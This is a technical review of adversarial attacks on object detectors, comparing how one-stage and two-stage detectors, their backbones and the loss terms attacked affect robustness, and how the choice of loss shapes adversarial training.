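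*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) tries to reduce the conflict by designing all the loss terms to hide the objects. One term pushes each prediction towards the background class, another changes the size of its box, and a third makes its location meaningless. The terms' intended effects on the output are consistent, but their gradients can still conflict at individual pixels.

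### Which term dominates the sum

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) measured how much each term contributes when an attack raises the full training loss of FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO detectors that already contain backdoors. The attack changed only pixels inside one object's box, with ε = 8 and 30 steps of size 2.

In FCOS and YOLOv5, most of the increase in the loss came from the class term, so attacking the full loss was much like attacking the class loss alone. In DINO, the increase was split more evenly between the class term and the other terms. Dunnett and colleagues think the models differ because FCOS and YOLOv5 have separate branches for class and position, while DINO uses the same attention layers for both.

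A term with a large share of the increase isn't necessarily the best one to attack. The share depends on how the detector weights its losses and how easily each one rises, and neither determines how many objects the detector then gets wrong. The measurements also come from detectors with backdoors, and could differ for ordinary ones. For YOLOv5, the paper describes the loss as a class part and a position part and calls this a simplification, so it is unclear how objectness, the strongest target in YOLOv4, entered the comparison.

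Dunnett and colleagues used these attacks to repair the detectors by training them to give correct answers on the attacked images. For backdoors that change labels, raising only the class loss worked measurably better than raising the full loss, but the difference was marginal for backdoors that make objects disappear.

They also recommend computing the loss only from predictions matched to the target object, because other predictions can pull the gradient in a different direction. Let g be the gradient from the target's predictions and r the gradient from all the others. If r is at most β times as long as g, and the inner product of g and r is at most ρ times the squared length of g in either direction, with ρ no greater than 1, then

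cos(g, g + r) ≥ (1 − ρ) / (1 + β)

A cosine of 1 means the full gradient points in the same direction as the target's gradient, and 0 means the two are perpendicular. With β = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the formula's lower bound on the cosine is only 0.16. The same formula applies if g is the class gradient and r is the box gradient. But it describes the gradient before PGD takes its sign, and taking the sign can change the direction considerably.

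## Whether two-stage detectors are harder to attack

When an attack may change every pixel, both one-stage and two-stage detectors can lose almost all their mAP. The strongest evidence for the common view that two-stage detectors are more resistant comes from attacks that may change only part of the image, and even there the difference depends on which losses the attacker uses.

### Five detectors under three attacks

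Li and Shafto, in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, compared YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN on COCO. In each image, they randomly chose two correctly detected objects that did not overlap, and attacked one (the target) by changing only pixels inside the other's box.

They ran vanishing, mislabeling and untargeted attacks, using the losses that suit each goal and detector. They drew 4,000 images for each combination of detector, attack and number of steps, which ranged from 10 to 200. Pixels in the changed box could take any value. Limiting each pixel's change to about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale made the attacks slightly less successful but left the trends the same.

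Li and Shafto compared the detectors using logistic regression, which estimates the logarithm of the ratio between two detectors' odds of a successful attack. The odds are the share of attacks that succeed divided by the share that fail, so a success rate of 33 percent means odds of about 0.49. For the vanishing attack, the estimate for Faster R-CNN relative to YOLOv3 is −2.352, so the odds of success against Faster R-CNN were about a tenth of those against YOLOv3 (e^−2.352 ≈ 0.095).

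The standard errors also imply approximate success rates. If an attack succeeds at the same rate p on two samples of n images, the squared standard error of the log odds ratio is

SE² = 2 / ( n · p · (1 − p) )

YOLOv3 and SSD had nearly equal odds under the vanishing attack, and the standard error for that comparison is 0.048. With n = 4,000, the rate p is about 0.32 for both. A rate of 0.68 would give the same standard error, but it doesn't fit the standard errors for the other detectors. We can calculate the remaining rates from the odds ratios.

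The table gives the odds ratio relative to YOLOv3 after 200 steps, with the implied success rate in percent in brackets.

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabeling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 (33) | 1 (16) | 1 (8) |
| SSD | 0.97 (32) | 1.43 (21) | 3.07 (22) |
| RetinaNet | 0.19 (8) | 0.13 (2) | 1.09 (9) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 (4) | 0.08 (1.5) | 1.10 (9) |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.15 (7) | 0.18 (3) | 0.74 (6) |

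Both two-stage detectors resisted the vanishing and mislabeling attacks much better than YOLOv3 and SSD did. RetinaNet did too, although it has only one stage. Li and Shafto call it as resilient as the two-stage detectors. That is roughly right, but the vanishing attack's odds of success were about twice as high on RetinaNet as on Faster R-CNN, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two detectors do not overlap.

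More steps would probably not close the gap. Going from 10 to 200 steps multiplied the odds of the vanishing attack succeeding by about 4.2 on YOLOv3 and 3.3 on Faster R-CNN, and Li and Shafto found that success levelled off after 200 steps.

### The gap shrinks when the attack uses every loss

Under the untargeted attack, neither Faster R-CNN nor RetinaNet differed significantly from YOLOv3. Compared with the vanishing attack, the untargeted attack had 0.19 times the odds of success on YOLOv3 and 2.2 times the odds on Faster R-CNN, which narrowed the gap between the two detectors. The two attacks did about equally well on RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN.

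Li and Shafto recommend two-stage detectors as a defense, arguing that they are more robust than YOLOv3 and SSD against all three attacks. When each two-stage detector is compared with YOLOv3 and SSD under each attack, eleven of the twelve comparisons support this advice. The exception is Faster R-CNN compared with YOLOv3 under the untargeted attack.

An attacker who will accept any kind of disruption can also choose the strongest attack for each detector. For YOLOv3 this is the vanishing attack, which succeeds about 33 percent of the time, and for Faster R-CNN it is the untargeted attack, which succeeds about 9 percent of the time. The odds ratio for Faster R-CNN relative to YOLOv3 is then 0.21 instead of 0.10. The same calculation for RetinaNet also gives 0.21. By this measure, Faster R-CNN is still clearly harder to attack than YOLOv3, but no harder than the one-stage RetinaNet.

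The advantage also has limits. In a follow-up experiment, Li and Shafto chose targets with confidence below 0.5 and large objects close to them. The untargeted attack then succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on RetinaNet and both two-stage detectors.

The untargeted attack may be weak on YOLOv3 because background boxes can dominate the attack's gradient. As a result, the attack may create many false objects while YOLOv3 still detects the target object.

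Random sampling could help explain why Faster R-CNN shows the opposite pattern. Li and Shafto ran MMDetection's models in training mode to obtain gradients. If they kept the usual sampling rules, the RPN's objectness loss would have left out the target's anchors in many steps of the vanishing attack. The untargeted attack keeps the target in the annotations, so the loss would have included its anchors far more often.

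Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because RetinaNet computes its class loss on nearly all anchors and still resisted the vanishing attack. Rerunning the attack on Faster R-CNN with every anchor and region in the loss would show how much sampling matters.

### The number of losses

Li and Shafto's results mostly contradict their prediction that two-stage detectors would be harder to attack because an attack has to change more losses at once.

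The mislabeling attack uses a single class loss on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but its odds of success on Faster R-CNN were 0.08 times those on YOLOv3. On Cascade R-CNN it uses three losses, and its odds of success were 2.3 times those on Faster R-CNN. The vanishing attack also succeeded more often on Cascade R-CNN, where it uses four losses, than on Faster R-CNN, where it uses two.

The results of the untargeted attack fit the prediction a little better. The attack did best on SSD, which has two losses, and worst on Cascade R-CNN, which has eight. But RetinaNet also has two losses, and the attack did no better on it than on Faster R-CNN, which has four.

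After seeing the results, Li and Shafto suggested almost the reverse, that more robust detectors may require a coordinated attack on all their losses. This fits the results for Faster R-CNN, where the attack using four losses beat the one using two, but not those for Cascade R-CNN, where using all eight losses brought no gain over four.

### How far the effect of a change reaches

Another explanation is that two-stage detectors use less of an object's surroundings. In *DPAttack*, Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) argue that each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller area of the image, noting that its feature map is 4 times smaller than the image in each direction, compared with 32 times for YOLOv4. The second stage also pools all the features inside a region with equal weight, so damaging a few of them should have less effect on the result.

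Their own attack placed thin patches on the objects, covering less than 2 percent of the image, and lowered every class score that exceeded the detection threshold. It counted as successful if the detector reported no boxes. The table gives the success rate in percent for grid-shaped patches on 1,000 COCO images.

| Lines in each direction | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 15.3 |
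| 2 | 100 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 84.6 |

Choosing the best patch shape for each image gave 98.3 percent on YOLOv4 and 76.5 percent on Faster R-CNN, even though the patches on Faster R-CNN covered slightly more pixels. The attack used only class scores on both detectors, so a difference in the number of losses can't explain this gap.

The argument about feature maps is less convincing. The factor of 32 applies only to YOLOv4's coarsest grid, and YOLOv4 also predicts boxes on two finer grids. The factor of 4 isn't fixed for Faster R-CNN either, since the original version used a feature map about 16 times smaller than the image. The area of the image that influences a feature also depends on how many layers come before it, and Wu, Dai and Xia neither measured nor varied that area.

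Li and Shafto's experiments provide a more direct measurement. They fitted a regression to the random-object data combined with data from a second experiment, in which they changed a square region beside the target and controlled its size and distance. The table gives the factor by which the odds of success change in that regression when a very small region moves farther from the target by 5 percent of the image's width or height.

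| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabeling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SSD | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| RetinaNet | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Under the vanishing and mislabeling attacks, distance protected the three resilient detectors far more than it protected YOLOv3 and SSD. This supports the idea that the resilient detectors rely less on distant context. However, RetinaNet again behaves like the two-stage detectors even though it has only one stage, so the second stage can't be the cause.

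Under the untargeted attack, distance mattered about as much for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN as for YOLOv3 and SSD. How far a change reaches therefore depends on the loss attacked as well as on the detector.

One possible reason is that an untargeted attack can remove an object without using context. Faster R-CNN passes only its best-ranked regions to the second stage, and detectors usually limit the number of boxes they report. Many confident false detections in one part of the image could therefore displace a real object elsewhere. In one of Li and Shafto's examples, an untargeted attack made Faster R-CNN miss a kite and report bananas that weren't there. Raising the limits on regions and boxes would test this explanation.

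Image size may account for part of the difference in reach. The images were 608 by 608 pixels for YOLOv3 and 512 by 512 for SSD. MMDetection's default settings for the other three detectors enlarge images to as much as 1,333 by 800. Five percent of the width was therefore 30 pixels for YOLOv3 but, if Li and Shafto used those defaults, up to 67 for Faster R-CNN. An effect that fades with distance in pixels would then appear in the table to fade within a smaller percentage of the width for Faster R-CNN.

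Other studies show that Faster R-CNN does use context. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes patches that make a detector miss every object of a chosen class without covering any of them. The paper groups Faster R-CNN with YOLO and SSD because all three process the whole image once, whereas the older R-CNN ran its network separately on each region. In Faster R-CNN, a region's features can therefore include information from outside the region.

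Li, Bian and colleagues attacked both kinds of detector with background patches and reduced their accuracy by almost the same proportion. They placed each patch at a distance from the objects of at least a fifth of the longest side of the largest object's box. With all three loss terms, the attack reduced mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 41 percent for the two-stage detectors and 43 percent for the one-stage detectors. The attack had a larger perturbation budget against the one-stage detectors, so the two-stage detectors were at least as vulnerable.

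That attack used only the RPN's outputs, but all of Li and Shafto's attacks on two-stage detectors included the head's class loss. The measures also differed, since mAP can fall because of false objects anywhere in the image, while Li and Shafto counted failures on one chosen object.

### Correction by the second stage

The second stage can move a displaced box back towards the object, which weakens some attacks on box positions. This correction can't directly explain Li and Shafto's results, because their vanishing and mislabeling attacks don't use a box-regression loss. Their untargeted attack does, and the gap between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 disappeared under it. If correcting boxes were the main defense, the gap should have been largest under that attack.

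An attacker can also target the box correction. Li, Chen and Hu attacked the box-regression loss of detectors trained on adversarial images. For Faster R-CNN, the gradient passed through both stages. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN kept 82 percent of its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the one-stage FCOS kept 95 percent. With a ConvNeXt-T backbone, Faster R-CNN kept 84 percent and FCOS 94 percent. In these tests, the second stage did not visibly protect Faster R-CNN against an attack on box positions.

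The order reversed when the attack used the class and box losses together. With ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN kept 59 percent and FCOS kept 52 percent. Which detector appears more robust therefore depends on the loss the attack uses, even when the backbone and training method are the same.

### RetinaNet and the shared backbone

Li and Shafto attribute RetinaNet's resilience to its focal loss. The focal loss changes how an attack weights anchors, and training with it may also change what the network learns. But Li and Shafto didn't test a RetinaNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy, or attack the existing one with a different loss. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which use softmax cross-entropy, were also resilient.

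All three resilient detectors used a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid network, which combines coarse and fine feature maps to detect objects of different sizes. The vulnerable detectors used other backbones, DarkNet-53 for YOLOv3 and VGG-16 for SSD. Backbone therefore separates the resilient detectors from the vulnerable ones exactly, whereas grouping by number of stages would put RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with the vulnerable ones.

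This makes the backbone a more plausible explanation than the second stage, but five detectors are too few to be sure. The backbone also can't explain everything, because Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet lost their advantage over YOLOv3 under the untargeted attack, even though their backbone hadn't changed. A fairer comparison would train YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with the same backbone and image size, then run the same vanishing attack on both.

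Li, Chen and Hu came closer to such a comparison. They trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR with each of two backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, then attacked the class loss with ε = 4. Both backbones had already been trained to classify images under attack, with 36.4 percent accuracy for ResNet-50 and 48.8 percent for ConvNeXt-T. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

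| Detector | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, class loss | ConvNeXt-T, no attack | ConvNeXt-T, class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 55.4 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 53.8 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 52.0 | 32.0 |

Changing the backbone raised mAP under attack by 4.3 to 6.9 points. With the same backbone, the three designs differed by at most 2.5 points, and Faster R-CNN was within a point of FCOS. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts specific to detection.

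They also found that adversarial images transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between those with the same design but different backbones. This suggests that much of the weakness lies in the features from the shared backbone. But their attacks covered the whole image, so the results don't show how a backbone affects an attack from a distance.

### Accuracy and confidence

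The resilient detectors were also the most accurate in Li and Shafto's experiment. Without an attack, mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was 29.5 percent for SSD, 33.7 for YOLOv3, 36.5 for RetinaNet, 37.4 for Faster R-CNN and 40.3 for Cascade R-CNN. Li and Shafto argue that accuracy doesn't explain the gap in resilience, and the differences in mAP support them. SSD and YOLOv3 are 4.2 points apart but had almost the same odds under the vanishing attack, whereas RetinaNet is only 2.8 points above YOLOv3 and had a fifth of YOLOv3's odds.

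Confidence may also matter, because a high score has to fall further before the detector stops reporting the object. Lower confidence made every attack easier on every detector. On Faster R-CNN, the odds of vanishing were 2.3 times as high for a target with a confidence of 0.5 as for one with a confidence of 0.9.

The regression that compares the detectors doesn't adjust for confidence, so higher scores could explain some of the gap. They are unlikely to explain most of the gap between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The odds of a successful attack differed tenfold between these two detectors, but a fall in confidence from 1.0 to 0.3, the lowest score that counted as a detection, multiplied the odds by only 4.3 on Faster R-CNN and 1.7 on YOLOv3.

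### Attacks on the whole image

Two-stage detectors lose most of their advantage when an attack covers the target, because the attack can then change the target's features directly. Faster R-CNN lost nearly all its mAP to TOG and to the attacks by Li, Chen and Hu, as did the one-stage detectors, so its second stage gave no useful protection at those perturbation budgets.

Nguyen and colleagues reran TOG on COCO with ε = 10 and ten steps. Their attacks left more of the mAP intact, which makes the detectors easier to compare. The table gives the mAP remaining after each attack, in percent, and in brackets the share of the original mAP that the attack removed.

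| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| Untargeted | 25.8 (56) | 21.7 (59) |
| Vanishing | 40.2 (31) | 32.1 (39) |
| Fabrication | 45.0 (23) | 38.3 (27) |

Faster R-CNN lost a smaller share of its mAP under each attack, but the differences are only 3 to 8 percentage points. Some percentages printed in the survey don't match its mAP values, so the shares above are calculated from the mAP values. For fabrication on Faster R-CNN, the survey prints a loss of 15 percent, but its mAP values give 23 percent. Using the printed figure would widen the gap for that attack.

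These attacks were far weaker than those of Li, Chen and Hu, who used twice as many steps but less than half the budget. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for a different software library and warn that their results may differ from the original results. A small gap under a weak version of an attack may not persist under a stronger version.

Their survey also repeats the claim from *DPAttack* that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, but their rerun of that attack doesn't settle the question. The attack removed 20 percent of Faster R-CNN's mAP. For YOLOv3, the survey reports a 23 percent loss but also a remaining mAP of 45.0, which would be a loss of only 15 percent. Faster R-CNN was harder to attack than YOLOv3 only if the 23 percent figure is the correct one.

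The survey's widest white-box comparison uses EBAD, an attack that uses class scores, objectness and box positions to try to change labels. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on 500 COCO images, using each detector's own gradients.

| Detector | Stages | Backbone | Share of mAP lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Two | ResNet-50 | 17.4 |
| FCOS | One | ResNet-50 | 18.3 |
| YOLOv3 | One | Darknet-53 | 22.8 |
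| RetinaNet | One | ResNet-50 | 27.4 |
| YOLOv3 | One | MobileNet | 43.4 |

Here RetinaNet was more vulnerable than the YOLOv3 with a Darknet backbone, the reverse of their order in Li and Shafto's vanishing and mislabeling tests. The two versions of YOLOv3 differed by more than 20 points, while Faster R-CNN and FCOS differed by less than one. As in Li, Chen and Hu's experiment, the backbone seems to matter more than the number of stages. However, EBAD is designed to cause wrong labels rather than low mAP, so a small drop in mAP doesn't necessarily mean that the attack failed.

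*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* reports successful attacks on sixteen detectors with different structures. Its attack uses only the class scores and positions of the best candidate boxes, so it can be applied the same way to one-stage and two-stage detectors.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 61 object detectors. It uses untargeted PGD and the closely related BIM, and doesn't attack the losses separately. Clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy under attack, which is further evidence that accuracy alone doesn't make a detector robust. Detectors with transformer backbones did slightly better than those with convolutional ones.

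The benchmark mainly compares detectors by backbone and number of parameters, not by number of stages. It lists the method of proposing boxes as one factor that appears to matter more than a detector's size, so the first stage may have some effect. But the benchmark uses a single untargeted attack, which can't show whether that effect depends on the loss. In Li and Shafto's experiment, the untargeted attack hid most of the difference between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

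*LipSSD*, from 2026, has the opposite limitation. Lébé and colleagues tested the class loss and the box-regression loss separately, along with DAG and three TOG attacks, but only on versions of SSD. Their modified versions limit how much a change in the input can change the network's output. Under the box-loss attack on Pascal VOC, these versions kept more mAP than the standard SSD even at small budgets, although they were less accurate without an attack. A one-stage detector can therefore be made more robust without adding a second stage.

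*PBCAT* (2025) presents a training method against patches and other visible patterns, which made Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR more robust. With standard training, FCOS had an average precision of 0.0 and 0.1 percent under two attacks that cover a person's clothing with a pattern, but 53.9 percent under an ordinary patch attack. A detector's apparent robustness can therefore also vary greatly with the form of the attack.

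## Which loss to attack during adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a detector more robust by training it on attacked images. For each batch of photographs, the training program attacks the images using the detector's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the detector gives the right answers anyway. The defender is looking for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

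where x is the image, y is the list of true annotations and δ is a perturbation within the budget ε. The inner maximization is an attack, so the defender has to decide which loss it should raise, just as an attacker does. The methods below all lower the whole training loss in the outer step. The choice of loss to attack therefore affects only which images the detector learns from.

The program has to attack an image again each time it comes up in training, because the weights have changed. Most of these methods save time by taking a single large step or using another shortcut instead of full PGD.

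### One example from each loss

The class and box gradients of a detector often conflict, so Zhang and Wang attack the two losses separately. They make two attacked copies of each image by taking single steps of size 8 from the same random starting point, one to raise the class loss and one to raise the box loss. They then train only on the copy with the higher total loss.

The rule avoids conflicts within a single image, but its choice still depends on the relative scale of the losses. Suppose the first image has a class loss of 6 and a box loss of 1, and the second has 3 and 3. The totals are 7 and 6, so the detector trains on the first. If the box loss had three times the weight, the totals would be 9 and 12, and the detector would train on the second.

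They trained SSD on Pascal VOC in five ways. The table gives mAP in percent on clean images and under four attacks with ε = 8. The training never used DAG or RAP.

| Loss attacked in training | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
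| Total | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Class or box, whichever raises the total more | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Every form of adversarial training added at least 16 points under every attack. Attacking the total loss gave worse results than the two-example rule in every column, which Zhang and Wang attribute to the conflicting gradients. The rule beat training on the class loss alone by 7.3 points under the class attack, and the two differed by 1.5 points or less in the other columns.

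Surprisingly, training on class-loss examples protected SSD better against the box attack than training on box-loss examples did, and slightly worse against the class attack. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* also reports that the class-trained version did better against the box attack, under ten-step attacks. But in that paper it did better against the class attack too, with 23.6 percent compared with 14.6 percent for the box-trained version.

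### Adding objectness on YOLOv4

Choi and Tian criticize this rule for ignoring objectness, the most damaging loss to attack in an undefended YOLOv4. Their version makes three adversarial examples, one from each loss, and trains on the one with the highest total loss together with the clean image. They used a single attack step with ε = 4 for training and tested the detectors with ten PGD steps at the same ε. The table gives mAP in percent.

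| Loss attacked in training | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, total-loss attack | COCO_traffic, objectness attack | COCO_traffic, total-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43 | 28.63 | 22.17 | 22.29 |
| Box | 37.86 | 37.61 | 33.23 | 32.10 |
| Class | 39.29 | 39.70 | 31.71 | 31.58 |
| Objectness | 49.43 | 48.83 | 33.30 | 32.69 |
| Total | 39.65 | 40.65 | 34.58 | 33.44 |
| Stronger of class and box | 36.13 | 35.94 | 33.26 | 33.20 |
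| Strongest of all three | 42.26 | 41.86 | 34.77 | 33.61 |

On KITTI, training on objectness alone beat the three-loss rule by 7 points under the objectness attack, but on COCO_traffic the three-loss rule was ahead by 1.5 points.

Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI than on COCO_traffic. If so, training a KITTI detector to resist attacks on one of these losses would weaken it against attacks on the other, and training on objectness examples alone would work better because the objectness gradient overlaps with both. On COCO_traffic, examples from all three losses would help. The KITTI results fit this explanation in one respect, since choosing between class and box examples worked less well than using either kind alone.

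The reversal may not need this much explanation, however. On COCO_traffic, all six forms of adversarial training ended within about 3 points of one another, and attacking the plain total loss came within 0.2 points of the three-loss rule. Choi and Tian report one result for each detector, so a gap of 1.5 points could be chance, whereas the large gap on KITTI does need an explanation.

If the three-loss rule always selected the objectness example, it would be identical to objectness-only training. The gap between them on KITTI suggests that the rule often selected class or box examples there, even though a single objectness step lowers an undefended YOLOv4's mAP far more than a class or box step does. This is possible because the rule compares losses, and a large rise in the loss need not mean many wrong detections. Counting how often the rule selected each example on the two datasets would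 test this.

The test attacks also favour objectness training, because both raise the objectness loss, either alone or as part of the total. Choi and Tian don't test the trained detectors against attacks on the class or box loss, so the detector that scored 49.43 could still be easy to trick into mislabelling objects. They don't report its accuracy on clean images either.

Some protection carries over between losses. On KITTI, adversarial training on the box loss alone raised mAP under the objectness attack by 9.4 points, and training on the class loss alone raised it by 10.9. Training on the objectness loss itself raised it by 21.0, about twice as much as either.

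### Attacking both losses with limits

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* attacks the class and box losses together but keeps any one object from dominating the attack by capping each object's class loss and box loss at 6. A class loss of 6 means the correct class has a probability of about 0.25 percent, and lowering that probability further would achieve little. Because a capped loss has no gradient, the attack then works on the remaining objects.

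The method also averages the loss within each class before averaging over the classes. Suppose nine boxes match people and one matches a dog. An ordinary average gives each box a weight of 0.1, so the people's boxes have 90 percent of the total weight. Class averaging gives the dog's box a weight of 0.5 and each person's box about 0.056.

Capping made a clear difference in a simpler version without class averaging. For SSD on Pascal VOC, a cap of 6 raised mAP from 17.3 to 21.8 percent under the class attack and from 31.0 to 33.4 percent under the box attack. It also lowered clean mAP from 46.9 to 43.0 percent.

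The gain over the paper's reimplementation of Zhang and Wang's rule was smaller. On Pascal VOC, the full method was ahead by 0.3 points under the class attack and 1.6 under the box attack, compared with 1.2 and 2.1 on COCO. The paper attributes the difference between datasets to the number of classes in each image, since averaging by class changes little when an image contains only one or two.

### Training for clean accuracy

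*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* uses attacked images mainly to make detectors more accurate on ordinary photographs. Its method, Det-AdvProp, follows Zhang and Wang's two-example rule but also trains on the clean image. It gives the attacked images their own batch normalization layers so that their unusual statistics don't distort the features of clean images, and discards these layers after training. The perturbations are small, with ε = 1 in most experiments.

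The paper compared several choices of loss on EfficientDet-D3, a one-stage detector. The table gives mAP in percent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, on COCO and on a copy of COCO corrupted with noise, blur, snow and similar distortions.

| Attacked images used in training | COCO | Corrupted COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 28.8 |
| Box loss | 47.1 | 30.0 |
| Class loss | 47.2 | 30.5 |
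| Total loss | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| Both examples, each with its own normalization | 46.7 | 30.6 |
| Stronger of the two (Det-AdvProp) | 47.6 | 30.8 |

Det-AdvProp scored best on both measures, but the choice of loss made little difference. On the larger EfficientDet-D5, Det-AdvProp beat class-loss training by only 0.1 points on each measure.

Det-AdvProp's use of clean images and separate normalization for clean and adversarial images probably mattered more than its rule for selecting adversarial examples. Zhang and Wang's training uses the same rule, but with ε = 1 it lowered EfficientDet-D3's clean mAP to 45.3 percent, while Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6 percent with the same ε.

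The result also depended on which boxes the attacked loss covered. In a version of the attack that pushed the detector towards random false labels, relabeling only the anchors on objects had almost no effect on the trained detector, even with ε = 5, but relabeling all anchors, including those on background, improved it.

These results provide little evidence about resistance to white-box attacks, because the tests used natural distortions and photographs from another dataset, not PGD. The normalization layers that remain after training were also trained only on clean images.

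### Robust backbones

The differences between these training losses almost disappeared when Li, Chen and Hu retested them with ε = 8 and 20 PGD steps of size 2. They trained detectors on Pascal VOC with Zhang and Wang's method, with the class-aware method and by attacking the total loss, then repeated all three with a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. The table gives mAP in percent for Faster R-CNN. The last column is the class-aware attack on both losses.

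| Training method | Backbone | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger of class and box | Ordinary | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Class-aware | Ordinary | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Total loss | Ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Stronger of class and box | Robust | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Class-aware | Robust | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |
| Total loss | Robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

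With the same backbone, the choice of loss changed mAP under the class attack by at most 1.4 points. The robust backbone and its accompanying training settings added about 13 points. On SSD, they added 4.5 to 6.7 points.

This conflicts with Zhang and Wang's finding that attacking the total loss is clearly worse. Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch, whereas Li, Chen and Hu started from a detector that already worked on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu also describe the two-example rule as taking the larger of the class and box losses for each object. This differs slightly from the original rule, so their paper may understate the original's advantage.

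Most of the 13 points came from the backbone. When Li, Chen and Hu kept the optimizer and learning rate the same, replacing the ordinary backbone with the robust one raised mAP under the class attack from 19.0 to 29.0 percent. With the robust backbone frozen during detector training, mAP was 30.0 percent. That backbone had been trained only against attacks on a classifier's loss, yet the detector's mAP under the box attack was still 49.9 percent.

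Fine-tuning can remove this advantage. With the optimizer that gave the best results, mAP under the class attack was 32.2 percent when the backbone was trained at a tenth of the full learning rate, but only 21.2 percent at the full rate. This may help explain why backbones pretrained on attacked images gave no lasting benefit in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, which fine-tuned the detectors on ordinary images for up to 300 passes through the data.

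The backbone probably matters because adversarial training needs many images, and the Pascal VOC training set has only 16,551. Training ten times as long on the detection data with an ordinary backbone did not close the gap.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a detector worse on ordinary images because it teaches the detector to rely less on patterns that are useful but easy for an attacker to alter. Zhang and Wang's SSD lost 24 of its 72 points on Pascal VOC and 12 of its 40 on COCO. In Li, Chen and Hu's tests, Faster R-CNN fell from 80.4 percent on Pascal VOC to between 58 and 60 with an ordinary backbone, but only to about 70 with a robust one. Det-AdvProp avoided this drop, but it used much smaller perturbations and did not show that its detectors resist attacks.

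The strength of the training attack also affects how much accuracy the detector loses on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu used a shortcut that updates both the image and the weights from the same gradient calculation, and repeated it several times on each batch. With two repeats, Faster R-CNN scored 75.7 percent on clean images and 25.7 percent under the class attack. With four, it scored 69.7 and 32.2 percent, and six repeats lowered both scores.

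Full ten-step PGD training took about ten times as long as the shortcut and reached 32.4 percent under the class attack, almost the same as the shortcut with four repeats.

Details unrelated to the attacked loss can matter as much as the choice of loss. Lébé and colleagues reproduced Zhang and Wang's training on SSD with and without batch normalization. The version without it scored 64.1 percent on clean images, compared with 46.6 percent for the version with it, and more than twice as high under the class attack. The two versions may also have used different optimizers, so batch normalization might not explain the whole difference.

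### Testing on losses the detector has not seen

An attacker who knows the weights can try every loss and use the one that works best, so a defence should be judged by its worst result. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, the detector trained on the box loss kept 26.5 percent under the attack it was trained against, but only 17.2 under DAG, which attacks class scores. Their two-example rule also did worst under DAG, but kept 28.5. The rule's advantage is clearer in these worst results than in the averages.

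Testing only against attacks on the losses used in adversarial training can lead to choosing the wrong detector. Lébé and colleagues applied the same adversarial training to a standard SSD and to one of their modified, less sensitive SSDs, attacking only the class and box losses. The table gives mAP in percent on Pascal VOC, with a typical change of about 2.5 per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. The last three attacks are from TOG.

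| Detector | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Modified SSD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

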